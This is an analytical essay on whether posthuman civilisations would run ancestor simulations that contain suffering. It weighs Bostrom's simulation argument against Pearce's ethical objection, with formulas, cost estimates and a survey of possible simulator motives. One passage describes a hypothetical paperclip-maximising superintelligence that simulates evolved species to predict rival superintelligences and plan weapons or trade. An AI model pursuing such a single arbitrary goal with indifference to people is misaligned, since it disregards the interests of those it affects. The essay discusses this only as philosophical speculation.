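# Would posthuman superintelligences run ancestor simulations that contain suffering?

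## Ancestor simulations and the argument that no one would run them

An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of a civilisation's own past, detailed enough for the people inside it to be conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, defined the term in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He argued that if advanced civilisations run many such simulations, most people with experiences like ours live inside one, and we should conclude that we probably do too.

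Whether advanced civilisations would run ancestor simulations depends partly on what they care about. David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, thinks they would refuse, because human history contains a great deal of agony and no being that understood it would recreate it. If he is right, we are probably not living in a simulation, and our descendants will never build one that contains conscious beings.

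### What a simulator would have to build

Bostrom concedes that nobody could simulate the whole universe atom by atom without radically new physics. A simulator would need to compute only the brains of the simulated people and as much of their surroundings as they could check. The inside of the Earth can be left blank, distant stars can be crude, and the software can fill in microscopic detail when somebody uses a microscope. If a person noticed a fault, the simulator could edit that person's brain or rewind a few seconds and try again. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom compares this with computer games, which draw only what the player sees. He replies to critics who calculate the computing power needed to simulate everything that a simulator wouldn't have to.

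Simulating brains therefore takes most of the computation. Bostrom multiplies 100 billion humans by fifty years each, thirty million seconds a year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. He puts the total for all of human history at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. (His figures multiply to more than ten times that, but he allows for much larger errors.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, built to a design that engineers already understand in principle, could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. It could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in far less than a thousandth of a second.

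Bostrom calls a civilisation with such machines posthuman, meaning that it has acquired most of the technology that physical law and the available matter and energy allow. The definition does not cover what a civilisation's members look like, how happy they are or how they treat anyone else. He does expect the simulators to be superintelligent, with minds that would greatly exceed the best human minds in nearly every cognitive field.

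Pearce uses "posthuman" in a richer sense than Bostrom, to mean descendants of ours who have rewritten their own biology and outgrown human prejudices. A reader who confuses the two senses can easily assume that anyone with a planet-sized computer must also be wise. Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, at least states the link between technology and morality as a premise. His "posthuman morality hypothesis" holds that a technologically advanced civilisation is likely to be morally advanced too, and would protect artificial beings that have interests of their own. He extrapolates this from the attention academics now give to the moral standing of robots and software, which is weak support for a claim about civilisations in general. He also excludes cruel or deranged simulators as philosophically uninteresting, so his paper doesn't help us judge how likely they are.

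### Whether simulated people could feel anything

None of this would trouble Pearce if the simulated people were not sentient, meaning that they could not have experiences such as pleasure and suffering. He points out that a simulated hurricane does not feel wet, and by the same reasoning a simulated toothache might not hurt.

Bostrom relies here on substrate independence, the thesis that a mind can run on any material that carries out the right computations. On this view a brain is one such material and a silicon chip could be another. He grants that some philosophers reject the thesis, takes it as given, and tries to assume as little of it as he can. He does not claim that a program is conscious because it talks and acts like a person. He assumes only that a computer would have experiences if it copied the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse.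 (In the earlier version of the paper, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), he had set the level of detail at whole neurons.)

He needs the assumption because we have experiences. If simulated people had none, we could not be among them, and we could learn nothing about ourselves from how many of them there were. Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020), gives a reason to expect simulated people to have experiences. For them to behave as real people do, the computations behind their behaviour would have to match those of a human mind very closely. Harris, in *The simulation argument reconsidered*, assumes that simulated people can be conscious and refers doubters to Bostrom and to the philosopher David Chalmers.

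Summers and Arvan (2021) argue in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* that if panpsychism or a close relative of it is true, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a physical brain wired up to a computer. Panpsychism is roughly the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world. Pearce's objection starts from the binding problem, the puzzle of how billions of separate nerve cells produce one unified experience. He thinks no classical digital computer can produce unified experience, however fast it runs and however complex its program.

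In *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce* (Lomeña, 2007), Bostrom said he believed that he would notice no difference if his mind ran on silicon. Pearce was sceptical, and added that some very smart people disagreed with him. He was still sceptical in his interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), but said that he might be mistaken and that experiments could settle the question.

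Pearce has two reasons for thinking that we do not live in an ancestor simulation. The first is that computers cannot host minds. If that is correct, nobody could run an ancestor simulation that contains suffering, so the question of whether running one would be ethical does not arise. The second reason is ethical, and here he grants for the sake of argument that simulated people would feel.

### The three alternatives

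Given cheap computing and conscious programs, Bostrom concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our level of development fail to become posthuman, most obviously because they die out.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and so, almost certainly, do we.

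To see why, suppose that the first two are false. Then a significant fraction of civilisations become posthuman, and a significant fraction of those run enormous numbers of ancestor simulations. Simulated people therefore outnumber everyone else many times over. We cannot tell from our experience whether we are simulated, so we should bet that we are in the simulated majority.

This reasoning is the simulation argument, and it does not establish which of the three statements is true. A person can accept it and still reject the simulation hypothesis, which is the claim that we live in a simulation. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's belief roughly evenly among the three statements. In the FAQ he gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and prefers not to name a number. He also reports that many people who hear the argument think it is obvious which statement is true, but disagree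 about which one it is.

Pearce favours the second. He expects extinction to stop being a realistic possibility within a century or two, once humans have settled other worlds and no single catastrophe can reach them all. That leaves the second alternative, abstention, in which civilisations able to run ancestor simulations choose to run none, or almost none. A lack of resources would hardly explain this choice, since the simulations would use a minute fraction of what a posthuman civilisation has. Either almost nobody with the means could want to run them, or laws would have to stop the people who did.

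Bostrom raises the possibility that all advanced civilisations come to recognise an ethical prohibition on ancestor simulations because their inhabitants suffer. But he writes that it is not clear from our current perspective that creating a human race is immoral, since we tend to see great value in our own existence. Civilisations would also have to agree on a social order that could enforce the prohibition.

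Gualeni rightly complains that Bostrom dismisses the idea too quickly, but he also treats it as a potential objection to the simulation argument. A universal ethical ban would not be an objection, because it would make the second of Bostrom's three alternatives true. Pearce's ethical case, if it succeeds, would likewise establish the second alternative and leave Bostrom's three-way conclusion intact.

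### Pearce's general position

In 1998 Pearce and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes the use of technology to overcome human biological limits. Pearce had published *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online manifesto, in 1995. In it he argued that our descendants will use genetic engineering and other technologies to remove suffering from all sentient life, including other animals. Creatures would still need signals to guide their behavior, and in his scheme these would be changes in well-being that never reach the level of pain.

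Pearce is also a negative utilitarian. Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on well-being, and negative utilitarians give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. In Pearce's strict version, happiness matters only when choosing between outcomes that contain equal suffering. He told Joy that he would turn down a huge, happy city if its happiness required one tormented child in a basement, and that non-existence would have been better than the history of life so far.

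He is uneasy about discussing this because it alienates most audiences and he thinks the campaign against suffering can do without it. A religious believer or a public health official could also support that campaign. He likewise presents his argument about simulations as one that any compassionate reader should accept. But most people would want to weigh the good in a rerun of human history before condemning it, which a negative utilitarian doesn't need to do.

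### The argument in steps

Pearce sets out the argument in HedWeb's *Objections*, a page on his website where he answers critics of *The Hedonistic Imperative*. In Objection 35, a critic draws on Bostrom to argue that there is a significant chance we are living in an ancestor simulation. If we are, the critic says, our advanced descendants either brought suffering back or never abolished it, so Pearce is wrong to call its return inconceivable. Pearce takes the challenge seriously and describes the simulation argument as perhaps the first interesting argument for a creator in two thousand years. Bostrom reprints this remark on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, with the label "exaggerated compliment". Pearce's reply is digressive, but it contains five steps.

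1. **An accurate rerun of history recreates its atrocities.** Pearce thinks that "running an ancestor simulation" sounds harmless only because the phrase hides its contents, so he lists them: Auschwitz, slavery, torture, witch-burning, child abuse. And since a finished program costs almost nothing to copy, simulators could repeat each of these any number of times. The doubt here is that simulators might edit the history, for instance by giving people false memories of pain that they never felt.

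2. **Posthumans would understand what those experiences are like.** Pearce counts blindness to the experience of others as a failure of intelligence as well as of morals, and so he expects minds to lose it as they become more intelligent. He uses the term full-spectrum superintelligence for a superintelligence with this kind of insight. A civilisation might, however, become superb at engineering without ever acquiring it.

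3. **A being that understood would not recreate them.** Someone with any inkling of what it is like to burn as a witch, or to spend a whole life in a veal crate, could not in Pearce's view set out to produce such states. Even present-day humans, he adds, would not choose to repeat their last toothache. The obvious worry is that a person can know exactly how much something hurts and be unmoved.

4. **So nobody will run ancestor simulations with sentient inhabitants.** This leaves posthumans free to study the past by simulating how their ancestors behaved, with no one inside to feel it, much as meteorologists simulate the weather. But a handful of civilisations that did not share the scruple could create more simulated people than have ever lived.

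5. **So our suffering is evidence that we do not live in a simulation.** Pearce himself puts the conclusion in terms of the future: he calls suffering "strong presumptive evidence" that our descendants will never run such simulations. Bostrom's paper connects the two claims, since he concludes that our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor simulation unless we are living in one now. The difficulty is that a faithful simulation would contain the same suffering as the original, so the suffering can count against simulation only if simulators really would abstain.

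Pearce fairly calls his own reasoning "long on rhetorical questions and short on definitive proof", and the hope that posthumans will care about all sentient beings speculative. His list of horrors shows that a bland description can make a terrible choice look like a research project. But the list is selective. The same program would also recreate every friendship and every childhood game, and a simulator who described it that way would sound like a benefactor.

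Lyons (2013), in *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, reaches Pearce's conclusion more directly, by arguing that a society that had embraced Pearce's philosophy would be morally bound not to simulate an era like ours. That is hard to dispute, but it applies only to societies that have embraced the philosophy. Pearce wants to establish the stronger claim that understanding alone would lead a civilisation to refuse, whatever creed it starts with. But he mostly asks what "posthumans" would decide, as if they would decide together, whereas the second alternative requires virtually every posthuman civilisation to abstain, and within each of them virtually every individual with the resources to run a simulation.

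## How many civilisations would have to abstain

In his 2003 paper Bostrom gives a short formula for the fraction of people who live in simulations. It also shows how close to universal abstention would have to be:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

- f_sim is the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations.
- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level of technology that survive to become posthuman.
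- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations. A civilisation also counts as interested if it merely contains some individuals who want to run them and can afford a significant number.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

Bostrom gets the formula by counting people. If the average civilisation has H members before it becomes posthuman, each ancestor simulation replays all of their lives and adds another H people. For every H people who lived outside a simulation, there are on average f_P × f_I × N_I × H people inside one. H cancels out when the number of simulated people is divided by the total number of people.

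### A worked example

Suppose that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, and that each posthuman civilisation interested in ancestor simulations runs a billion of them. Then f_P × N_I is 100 million. If every posthuman civilisation were interested, simulated people would outnumber everyone else by 100 million to one. Simulated people would be a minority only if fewer than one in 100 million posthuman civilisations were interested.

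Even then we would have nearly an even chance of living in a simulation. The chance would fall to 1% only if no more than about one posthuman civilisation in ten billion were interested in running ancestor simulations. If one in a million were, about 99% of people like us would live in simulations.

The result depends mostly on N_I. The table keeps f_P at one in ten and shows how rare interested civilisations would have to be.

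| Ancestor simulations run by each interested civilisation | Interested civilisations, if half of all people are simulated | Interested civilisations, if 1% of all people are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | all of them | about 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | about 1 in 10 trillion |

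Changing f_P makes less difference than changing N_I, because f_P cannot exceed 1. If all civilisations became posthuman instead of a tenth of them, the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested would have to be only ten times smaller to offset this. N_I is limited only by the computing power available to a civilisation.

### What a simulation costs

Bostrom's estimate of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for one run of human history is lower than the product of the figures he used. With a year of about 31.5 million seconds, which he rounded to thirty million, the product is roughly 1.6 × 10³⁴ to 1.6 × 10³⁷. His 2001 draft used three million seconds a year, a tenth of the true figure, and gave a total of 10³² to 10³⁵, which was fifteen times too low even for those inputs. For publication he corrected the length of the year and raised the total tenfold, but he did not fix the multiplication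 error.

The mistakes weaken Bostrom's argument only slightly. At 10⁴² operations a second, a planet-sized computer would finish a run in 16 billionths of a second on the low estimate and 16 millionths on the high one. The billion runs in the example would take between 16 seconds and four and a half hours. Bostrom's claim that a run needs less than a millionth of the computer's power for one second is wrong on the high estimate.

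Somebody who controlled only a trillionth of that computer could still simulate the whole of human history between two and 2,000 times in a year. Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding its cooling and power supply, that performs 10²¹ instructions a second. A billion such cubes would roughly match the trillionth share and fit into a space ten metres long, wide and high.

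Physics may allow much smaller machines. In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020), the computer scientists Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard consider a computer with the mass of a human brain that uses a billionth of the computing power theoretically available in its matter. At 10¹⁶ operations a second per brain, it could run 1.4 × 10²⁵ brains in real time, about a seventh of the number Bostrom expects from a planet.

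Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard, however, think Bostrom underestimates the computation needed to simulate everything outside the brain. Bostrom assumes the surroundings need little, partly because human senses take in only about 10⁸ bits a second. They reply that solving chess is not easy just because a game has only three possible results. A simulator has to work out which bits will fool everyone, including physicists in the middle of an experiment. The objection is fair, but the extra computation would have to be enormous to make sufficient abstention plausible. If the surroundings took a thousand times as much computation as the brains, the same computing power would allow about a thousandth as many runs, and the threshold in the example would move from one civilisation in 100 million to one in 100,000.

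Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard also derive a much stricter limit for the case where simulated people run simulations of their own. The outermost computer must then carry out the computation for those simulations too. If it needs 100 operations to carry out one operation inside the simulation, their formula implies that fewer than 1% of all people are simulated, however many civilisations are interested in running simulations. But the limit holds only if simulators let the people they create build powerful computers and keep supplying the computation those computers need. In the FAQ, Bostrom answers the general worry about nested simulations by pointing out that simulators could intervene or end the run. A simulator interested only in history before the posthuman stage could end the run when that stage begins.

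### Why moral agreement is not enough

Under Bostrom's definition, a civilisation still counts as interested if almost everyone in it disapproves of ancestor simulations but a few rich dissenters are free to run them. For a civilisation to no longer count as interested, he therefore requires either moral agreement backed by an enforceable ban or a loss of desire among almost everyone with the means to run simulations. In a rough summary written in reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, Bostrom (2009) mentions only the loss of interest.

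Estimates of the computation required support his claim. If one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, simulated people are a minority only if posthuman civilisations run fewer than ten ancestor simulations each, on average, over their entire existence. Suppose each posthuman civilisation contains a single offender with a trillionth of one planet-sized computer. The offender could complete ten simulations in five years on the high estimate of the computation needed, and in about two days on the low estimate. Even on the high estimate, more than 99% of people like us would live in simulations if the offenders continued for a thousand years. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard also expect that infrequent breaches of a law or taboo would be enough to make the simulated share of people significant.

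Pearce could answer that no ban will be needed, because posthumans who understand suffering will not want to recreate it. That would be true only if everyone able to run the simulations lost the desire to do so. Bostrom notes that many people alive today would run ancestor simulations if they could afford to. He concludes that abstention would hold only if posthuman societies contained no fairly wealthy, independent individuals who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them.

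A single dominant authority, such as a world government without rivals, could enforce a ban without changing what anybody wants, but it would have to control the computers. If offenders needed a building full of Drexler's sugar-cube-sized computers, inspectors could look for the power supply and the waste heat. But machines as dense as the one Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard describe would fit the same computing power into something lighter than a grain of sand, so the authority would probably have to supervise people as closely as it supervised hardware.

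An authority with that much control could run as many simulations as it liked. Suppose that every posthuman civilisation has such an authority, that each authority decides separately, and that one in a hundred favours ancestor simulations. In the worked example, simulated people would still outnumber everyone else by a million to one. So a dominant authority makes a ban easier to enforce within a civilisation, but it doesn't make different civilisations choose the same policy.

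### Whether civilisations choose independently

Civilisations that never communicate can still reach the same decision for the same reason, just as two strangers can get the same answer to a sum. Pearce's argument depends on something like this. If understanding suffering is enough to make any mind refuse to simulate it, then every civilisation that gains this understanding will refuse, and their choices are not independent.

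Suppose that each civilisation has a 1% chance of running ancestor simulations. If they choose independently, about one in a hundred will run them, and in the worked example we almost certainly live in a simulation. If a common cause makes them all choose alike, there is a 99% chance that none will run them, and our chance of living in a simulation is about 1%. Pearce's argument therefore needs one claim to be true, that advanced minds would come to share the relevant values, rather than a separate claim about each of a hundred million civilisations.

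The astronomer Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, also treats the question as all or nothing. He combines "nobody can" and "nobody will" into one hypothesis, gives it the same initial probability as the hypothesis that civilisations do run simulations, and averages over the two. This puts our chance of living in a simulation at just under one half, however many simulations there would be. The result depends on his initial probabilities. Dividing belief equally among Bostrom's three alternatives would give about one third by the same method.

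The common cause would also have to work almost without exception. In the worked example, even if it led 9,999 of every 10,000 posthuman civilisations to abstain, the remaining one would be enough to put 99.99% of people like us in simulations. In an infinite universe there would be infinitely many exceptions, however rare they were. Bostrom deals with this in the FAQ by comparing densities. He takes the fraction of observers of a given kind inside a sphere and finds the limit it approaches as the sphere grows. By this measure, abstention could still prevail if the exceptions were sparse enough.

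Harris proposes that civilisations might all abstain out of fear. A civilisation that might itself be simulated cannot know how much computing power remains in the machine that runs it. Starting its own simulations might overload that machine or alarm the operators into switching it off. Harris argues that if this is a good reason for any civilisation to abstain, it is a good reason for all of them. Each can also act on it without the others, whereas a country that cuts its carbon emissions depends on other countries to do the same.

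Fear could restrain even a civilisation that cared nothing for simulated people, which gives it an advantage over ethics. But an individual who thought the risk tiny, or did not mind dying, could still endanger everyone else, so a frightened civilisation would still need to enforce abstention. And if a civilisation became confident that all the others abstained, it would have little reason to think it was simulated, and so little to fear.

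Lincoln Cannon's essay *Technological Uniformity Saves the Simulation* (2025) also addresses how much we can infer about one civilisation from another's behaviour. Cannon is answering Brian Eggleston's objection that we can conclude we are simulated only if some civilisation other than our own descendants has already run ancestor simulations. He replies with the principle that if a technology is feasible and beneficial and one civilisation achieves it, others in similar conditions probably have achieved it or will, "barring radically unique physics or values".

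This principle implies that many civilisations could run ancestor simulations, but it leaves open whether they would. Pearce would have to extend it from technology to values before evidence that our own descendants would refuse could count as evidence about other civilisations. Otherwise, we could infer almost nothing about them from a compassionate future for humanity.

### The gap in the formula

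In the formula, H cancels out because Bostrom uses the same average population for civilisations that run simulations and civilisations that don't. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) showed that this can give the wrong answer. For example, a universe might contain one civilisation of 100 trillion people that never becomes posthuman, and another of 100 billion that becomes posthuman and runs ten ancestor simulations. The formula puts 83% of all people in simulations. The true figure is about 1%, because the ten simulations contain only a trillion people in total.

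Bostrom and Kulczycki's first repair is to assume that the average populations of simulating and non-simulating civilisations do not differ by an astronomical factor, for example one million. If civilisations that run simulations have about 100 billion members before becoming posthuman, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion to break the assumption. Even with 20 billion people alive at a time, that would take some 100 million years. Bostrom and Kulczycki reasonably think that a species like ours would have died out or become posthuman by then.

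Their other repair is to count only people at our point in history, such as the person whose birth was the billionth closest in time to the building of the first one-megahertz processor. Any history contains at most one such person, however many people it contains overall. A civilisation therefore gains no extra weight from spending a long time at a pre-posthuman stage, even if it never leaves that stage.

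In *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, Wehr (2017) found a mistake in the proof behind the first repair. With the thresholds that Bostrom and Kulczycki chose, and populations that may differ by a factor of a million, the proof works only if a "significant number" of simulations means about a trillion. A civilisation that ran a billion would then count as abstaining. Wehr concludes that the argument is much less impressive than it sounds, and he is right that the vague phrase stands for a very large number. But even on the high estimate of the computation required, one planet-sized computer could run a trillion ancestor simulations in six months.

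Unequal populations could in principle make Pearce's position much easier to defend. If civilisations that ran no simulations were a million times as populous before the posthuman stage, the threshold in the worked example would rise from one interested civilisation in 100 million to one in a hundred. But the ethical argument gives no reason to expect such a difference. A civilisation decides whether to run ancestor simulations after becoming posthuman, when everyone who counts towards H has already been born.

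## What simulators might want, and whether it requires beings who feel

A civilisation's reason for running ancestor simulations determines how much it would give up by doing as Pearce asks. A simulator who only wants to know what people did might find out from a program without conscious inhabitants, but one who wants to bring the dead back to life would need the inhabitants to be conscious. The reason also affects what we can infer about whether we live in a simulation, since we are conscious and could only be in one that has conscious inhabitants.

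### Behaviour without experience

Pearce suggests on HedWeb that posthumans could simulate their ancestors' behaviour the way we simulate the weather. Such a program might compute where an army marched, what a crowd shouted and how a patient described a toothache, without anyone feeling pain.

A simulator could try to leave the toothache out in two ways, which the comparison with weather doesn't distinguish. One is to use less detail, as forecasters do when they divide the air into large blocks instead of following each molecule. A historian could likewise represent a town with a few thousand simple, rule-following agents, and almost nobody would think those agents felt anything. The other is to copy every brain in the town synapse by synapse and maintain that the copies feel nothing because they are only calculations, a claim many philosophers would reject. So for each purpose, it matters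 how much detail the simulator needs.

### What each purpose requires

*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) lists purposes for running simulations and gives guesses of how many runs some of these purposes would require. The table uses those guesses where available. Here, a purpose "needs" conscious inhabitants if it would fail without them, though a simulator might still create them as a by-product when the purpose doesn't need them.

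| Purpose | Needs conscious inhabitants? | Needs their suffering? | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical and social research | Only if cruder models predict badly | Only to study suffering itself | One to very many |
| Testing how civilisations develop | Only if cruder models predict badly | No | Thousands or more |
| Entertainment | Rarely | Rarely | Very many |
| Profit | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer | As many as customers will buy |
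| Bringing back the dead | Yes | Possibly | One, or very many |
| Estimating rivals' values | Probably not | No | Very many, perhaps trillions |
| Threats and cruelty | Yes, unless a bluff works | Yes | Tens to thousands for blackmail, no limit for cruelty |

**Historical and social research.** The legal scholar Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, expects a future society to create large numbers of completely realistic simulations of the past and to overcome any ethical or legal obstacles. His mailing-list message *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?* (2006) lists four motives: reflective nostalgia, historical research, testing new forms of artificial intelligence, and backing up civilisation in dangerous times. Someone nostalgic for a lost street needs the simulated neighbours only to be convincing. A backup has to preserve real people, but it can be stored without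 being run.

Research is harder to classify. A historian who wants to know whether the First World War would have broken out without the assassination in Sarajevo has to replay 1914 many times, with ministers and generals who decide as the real ones would have. The historian needs these simulated people to have feelings only if a model without feelings couldn't predict those decisions. Current attempts with language models are crude. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* describes asking a model for the opening chapter of a prize-worthy novel, once as if in 2005 and once as if in 2015. The differences did not clearly match the changes that literary scholars debate. But that is a failure of simple prompting and doesn't show that an accurate model would have to be conscious.

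Some research would be about the experience itself, such as what slavery was like for the enslaved, and would need people who suffer. But the beings Pearce describes already understand such experiences, so they would have the least to learn from recreating them.

**Simulators might want to test how civilisations develop.** In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, a report for the Sentience Institute, the philosopher Bradford Saad (2023) imagines researchers running many variations of the twenty-first century and counting how often nuclear war breaks out. They could also test a dangerous technology in a simulation before anyone built it, or rerun human evolution under different conditions to see whether the same moral beliefs emerged. Turchin and colleagues add that a civilisation might investigate why we see no aliens by simulating other civilisations and recording how they end.

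All of this requires knowing how often outcomes occur, which takes repeated runs. To estimate the chance of something that happens in one history out of a hundred, with a typical error of a tenth of that chance, a researcher needs about 10,000 runs. If one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, and more than one in a thousand of those runs a single study of this size, simulated people outnumber unsimulated people. This assumes that the runs contain conscious people.

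Saad points out that even a superintelligence could not predict a society's future from fundamental physics, because the calculation would be too large. It would have to approximate, and simulations are good for that, which he offers as a reason to expect research simulations to remain useful. But the same point also supports Pearce, because a researcher who has to leave some things out of a simulation might be able to leave out the feelings.

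**Entertainment.** Most simulations people make today are films and games, and Turchin and colleagues suggest extrapolating from that, but they note that most people's lives would make a dull game. Saad presumes that the simulated beings in *StarCraft II* and *Civilization*, dozens of whom can die in a single round, feel nothing. He worries, though, that later games might contain conscious characters without the players knowing.

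A player sees only what characters do and say, so good acting is enough. But some people might care whether anyone was really in love or really afraid, just as a football supporter might lose interest after learning that the match was computer-generated. An audience that wanted real fear would want real suffering too. There could be an enormous number of these simulations, since every member of a posthuman civilisation could have a private world.

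**Profit.** Katsamakas (2023) argues in *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* that even a rich individual would need an economic justification for simulating a universe. He describes three arrangements, in which an organisation runs the simulation for its own use, sells access to clients, or operates a platform where outsiders add content. Clients might use the simulation for teaching, research, entertainment or a museum exhibit. A profitable simulation would therefore need conscious inhabitants only if customers required them, but competition between firms and falling costs could lead to many more simulations.

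Katsamakas also suggests that a simulation lasting fifteen billion years would be a poor use of time, which might count against the idea that we live in one. But Katsamakas confuses simulated time with the simulator's time. On Bostrom's figures, simulating all of human history could take the simulator a fraction of a second.

Simulated people could also earn money by working. Saad fears that the most productive virtual workers might be anxious and intensely focused, in which case their employers would profit from their distress. But an employer doesn't need to simulate the past to get virtual workers.

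**Bringing back the dead.** Turchin and colleagues imagine a superintelligence that reconstructs dead people by gathering whatever records they left and simulating the whole world. Each person would live through their original life, die, and wake up somewhere better. If the simulator did this correctly, one run would be enough.

People already make digital imitations of the dead. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*, discuss their use in Holocaust testimony and in coping with grief. Sparrow and Zhang (2025), in *Re-animating the ancestors*, consider their use in Chinese ancestor veneration. These imitations are for the living, who may be satisfied with a familiar voice and manner, but an unconscious imitation achieves nothing if the aim is to benefit the dead person.

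This motive is awkward for Pearce because it comes from compassion. A simulator who loved the dead might accept their suffering as necessary to restore the same people, with the characters and memories that their lives gave them. (Whether that would be right is a separate ethical question, and a simulator might be able to build the finished person without replaying the life.) Turchin and colleagues also describe a benevolent reason to run huge numbers of resurrections. If cruel simulators copied people too, a kind one could try to make more copies than they did, so that anyone unsure which simulation they were in would probably be in a good one. Turchin and colleagues question whether this is feasible or desirable.

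**Estimating the values of rivals.** In James Miller's online essay *Our Reality*, the simulator is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence that devotes everything to one arbitrary goal, conventionally making paperclips. It expects to meet other superintelligences as it spreads through space, and it wants to predict their values so that it can decide how many resources to put into weapons and whether it can trade. Since evolved species build superintelligences, it simulates a great many evolved species up to the point where they build one. It stops there because a simulated superintelligence might be dangerous, and rivals might regard the simulation as a hostile act.

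Turchin and colleagues describe a related use, in which a simulator simulates so many copies of hostile machines that any real one has to suspect it is being tested. They think this might take trillions of simulations.

Pearce's argument would not deter a paperclip maximiser, which does not care about suffering. But for the same reason it has no wish to create anyone who suffers, and it has a strong wish to save computing power. In Miller's account, it fakes most of history and may leave many apparent people unconscious. *Our Reality* lists, among reasons the idea may be wrong, the possibility that efficient simulations would have no conscious observers. One commenter points out that engineers simulate cars and aircraft without following each molecule, so the maximiser could run far more simulations by using simple models that roughly predict which machine a species will build. Another replies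 that the people closest to building the machine might still need detailed brains, in which case each simulation could have a small conscious population. So although the maximiser has a strong reason to run simulations, it has a much weaker reason to fill them with people like us.

**Threats and cruelty.** Some simulators might want to cause suffering. Saad describes agents who torment simulated minds to make their threats believable, and others who enjoy doing harm. A sadist could simulate as many victims as the hardware allowed, perhaps in worse pain than any brain can produce, and outsiders could not easily inspect the machine. Ethical arguments would not dissuade such a person. But a sadist has little reason to reproduce a real century accurately, since much of it would be uneventful.

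### Whether an accurate copy would feel

Simulations run for research, testing or the study of rivals must reproduce behaviour accurately. Whether they would also create suffering depends on whether a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person is conscious.

Pearce's argument that it is not begins with the binding problem. A spectator at a football match sees many players at once, each with a colour, a shape and a direction, in a single scene. The spectator's brain consists of some 86 billion separate nerve cells. People with simultanagnosia, a neurological disorder, can see only one object at a time, and Pearce uses their condition to show how much we depend on binding. Vinding, in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, sums up the argument in four steps, which Pearce accepts:

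1. Our experience is unified.
2. Everything that exists is physical, and an experience is identical with some physical state.
3. A unified experience must therefore be a unified physical state.
4. Only a quantum coherent state is unified in the required way.

Pearce uses "quantum coherent state" to mean a state that physicists treat as a single whole instead of a collection of parts. Digital computers work because their ones and zeros stay separate. Pearce argues that even if each bit had a tiny experience, a running program would not combine those experiences into those of a single subject.

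The last step is the weakest because it requires quantum coherence to play a role in the brain that most neuroscientists consider unnecessary. Pearce calls his theory a conjecture and grants that many researchers would find it ridiculous. But as Vinding observes, a person can accept the first three steps, leave open which physical states are unified, and still doubt that present-day digital computers have any unified states.

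Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects, and its interactions with other states. This view supports Bostrom's assumption about fine-grained copies of brains, because such a copy would include the processing that joins colours and shapes into a scene. Saad also counts close functional similarity to a brain as a reason to think a simulated brain is conscious.

David Chalmers gave a well-known argument for this conclusion. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a man's nerve cells one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The man's behaviour never changes, and he goes on describing the bright red of a tomato. If chips could not support experience, his experience of red would have to fade or vanish at some point while he went on sincerely describing it, with his reasoning intact. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the experience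 remains.

Pearce can reply that the chips might be unable to send the same signals. He suggests on HedWeb that carbon chemistry may do things in the brain that a coarser copy would miss. A functionalist will then ask for a finer copy, since an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, only more slowly. Pearce answers that this would reproduce inputs and outputs but not how anything feels, and that a calculation lasting milliseconds would not feel like one lasting millennia. The example about speed is unconvincing, because a simulated person's thoughts and clocks would slow down together and the person could not notice the change.

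The disagreement is unresolved. Functionalists have to accept that a unified mind could arise from parts that only exchange signals. Vinding objects that these parts could even be lighthouses flashing at each other across hundreds of kilometres. Pearce's view commits him to accepting that an unconscious program could write long essays about the unity of its experience.

### What each view implies for the ethics

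If Pearce is right that computers can't feel, posthumans could simulate the worst centuries in history on them without hurting anyone. But he told Vinding that some artificial networks of organic nerve cells could suffer, and he considers the present development of "mini-brains" reckless. A simulator who insisted on inhabitants who feel could therefore grow human brains and connect them to a digital world.

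A posthuman civilisation could make enough living brains to rerun human history. Brains for all 100 billion people in Bostrom's estimate would weigh about 140 million tonnes, a tiny fraction of a planet's mass. However, living brains think at their usual speed, so a complete rerun would take as long as history did. Simulators would therefore run far fewer histories, but the ethical question would remain for those who wanted to resurrect people or to hurt them.

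If the functionalists are right, a compassionate simulator has to choose between accuracy and avoiding suffering. Coarse models hurt nobody but may get history wrong, while a copy of every synapse should get more of it right but would contain people in pain. Nobody knows how much detail could be removed before experience disappeared, or how much accuracy would be lost by then. If the model were still accurate enough at that point, Pearce's posthumans could study their ancestors with an almost clear conscience. Otherwise, they would have to give up knowledge they wanted.

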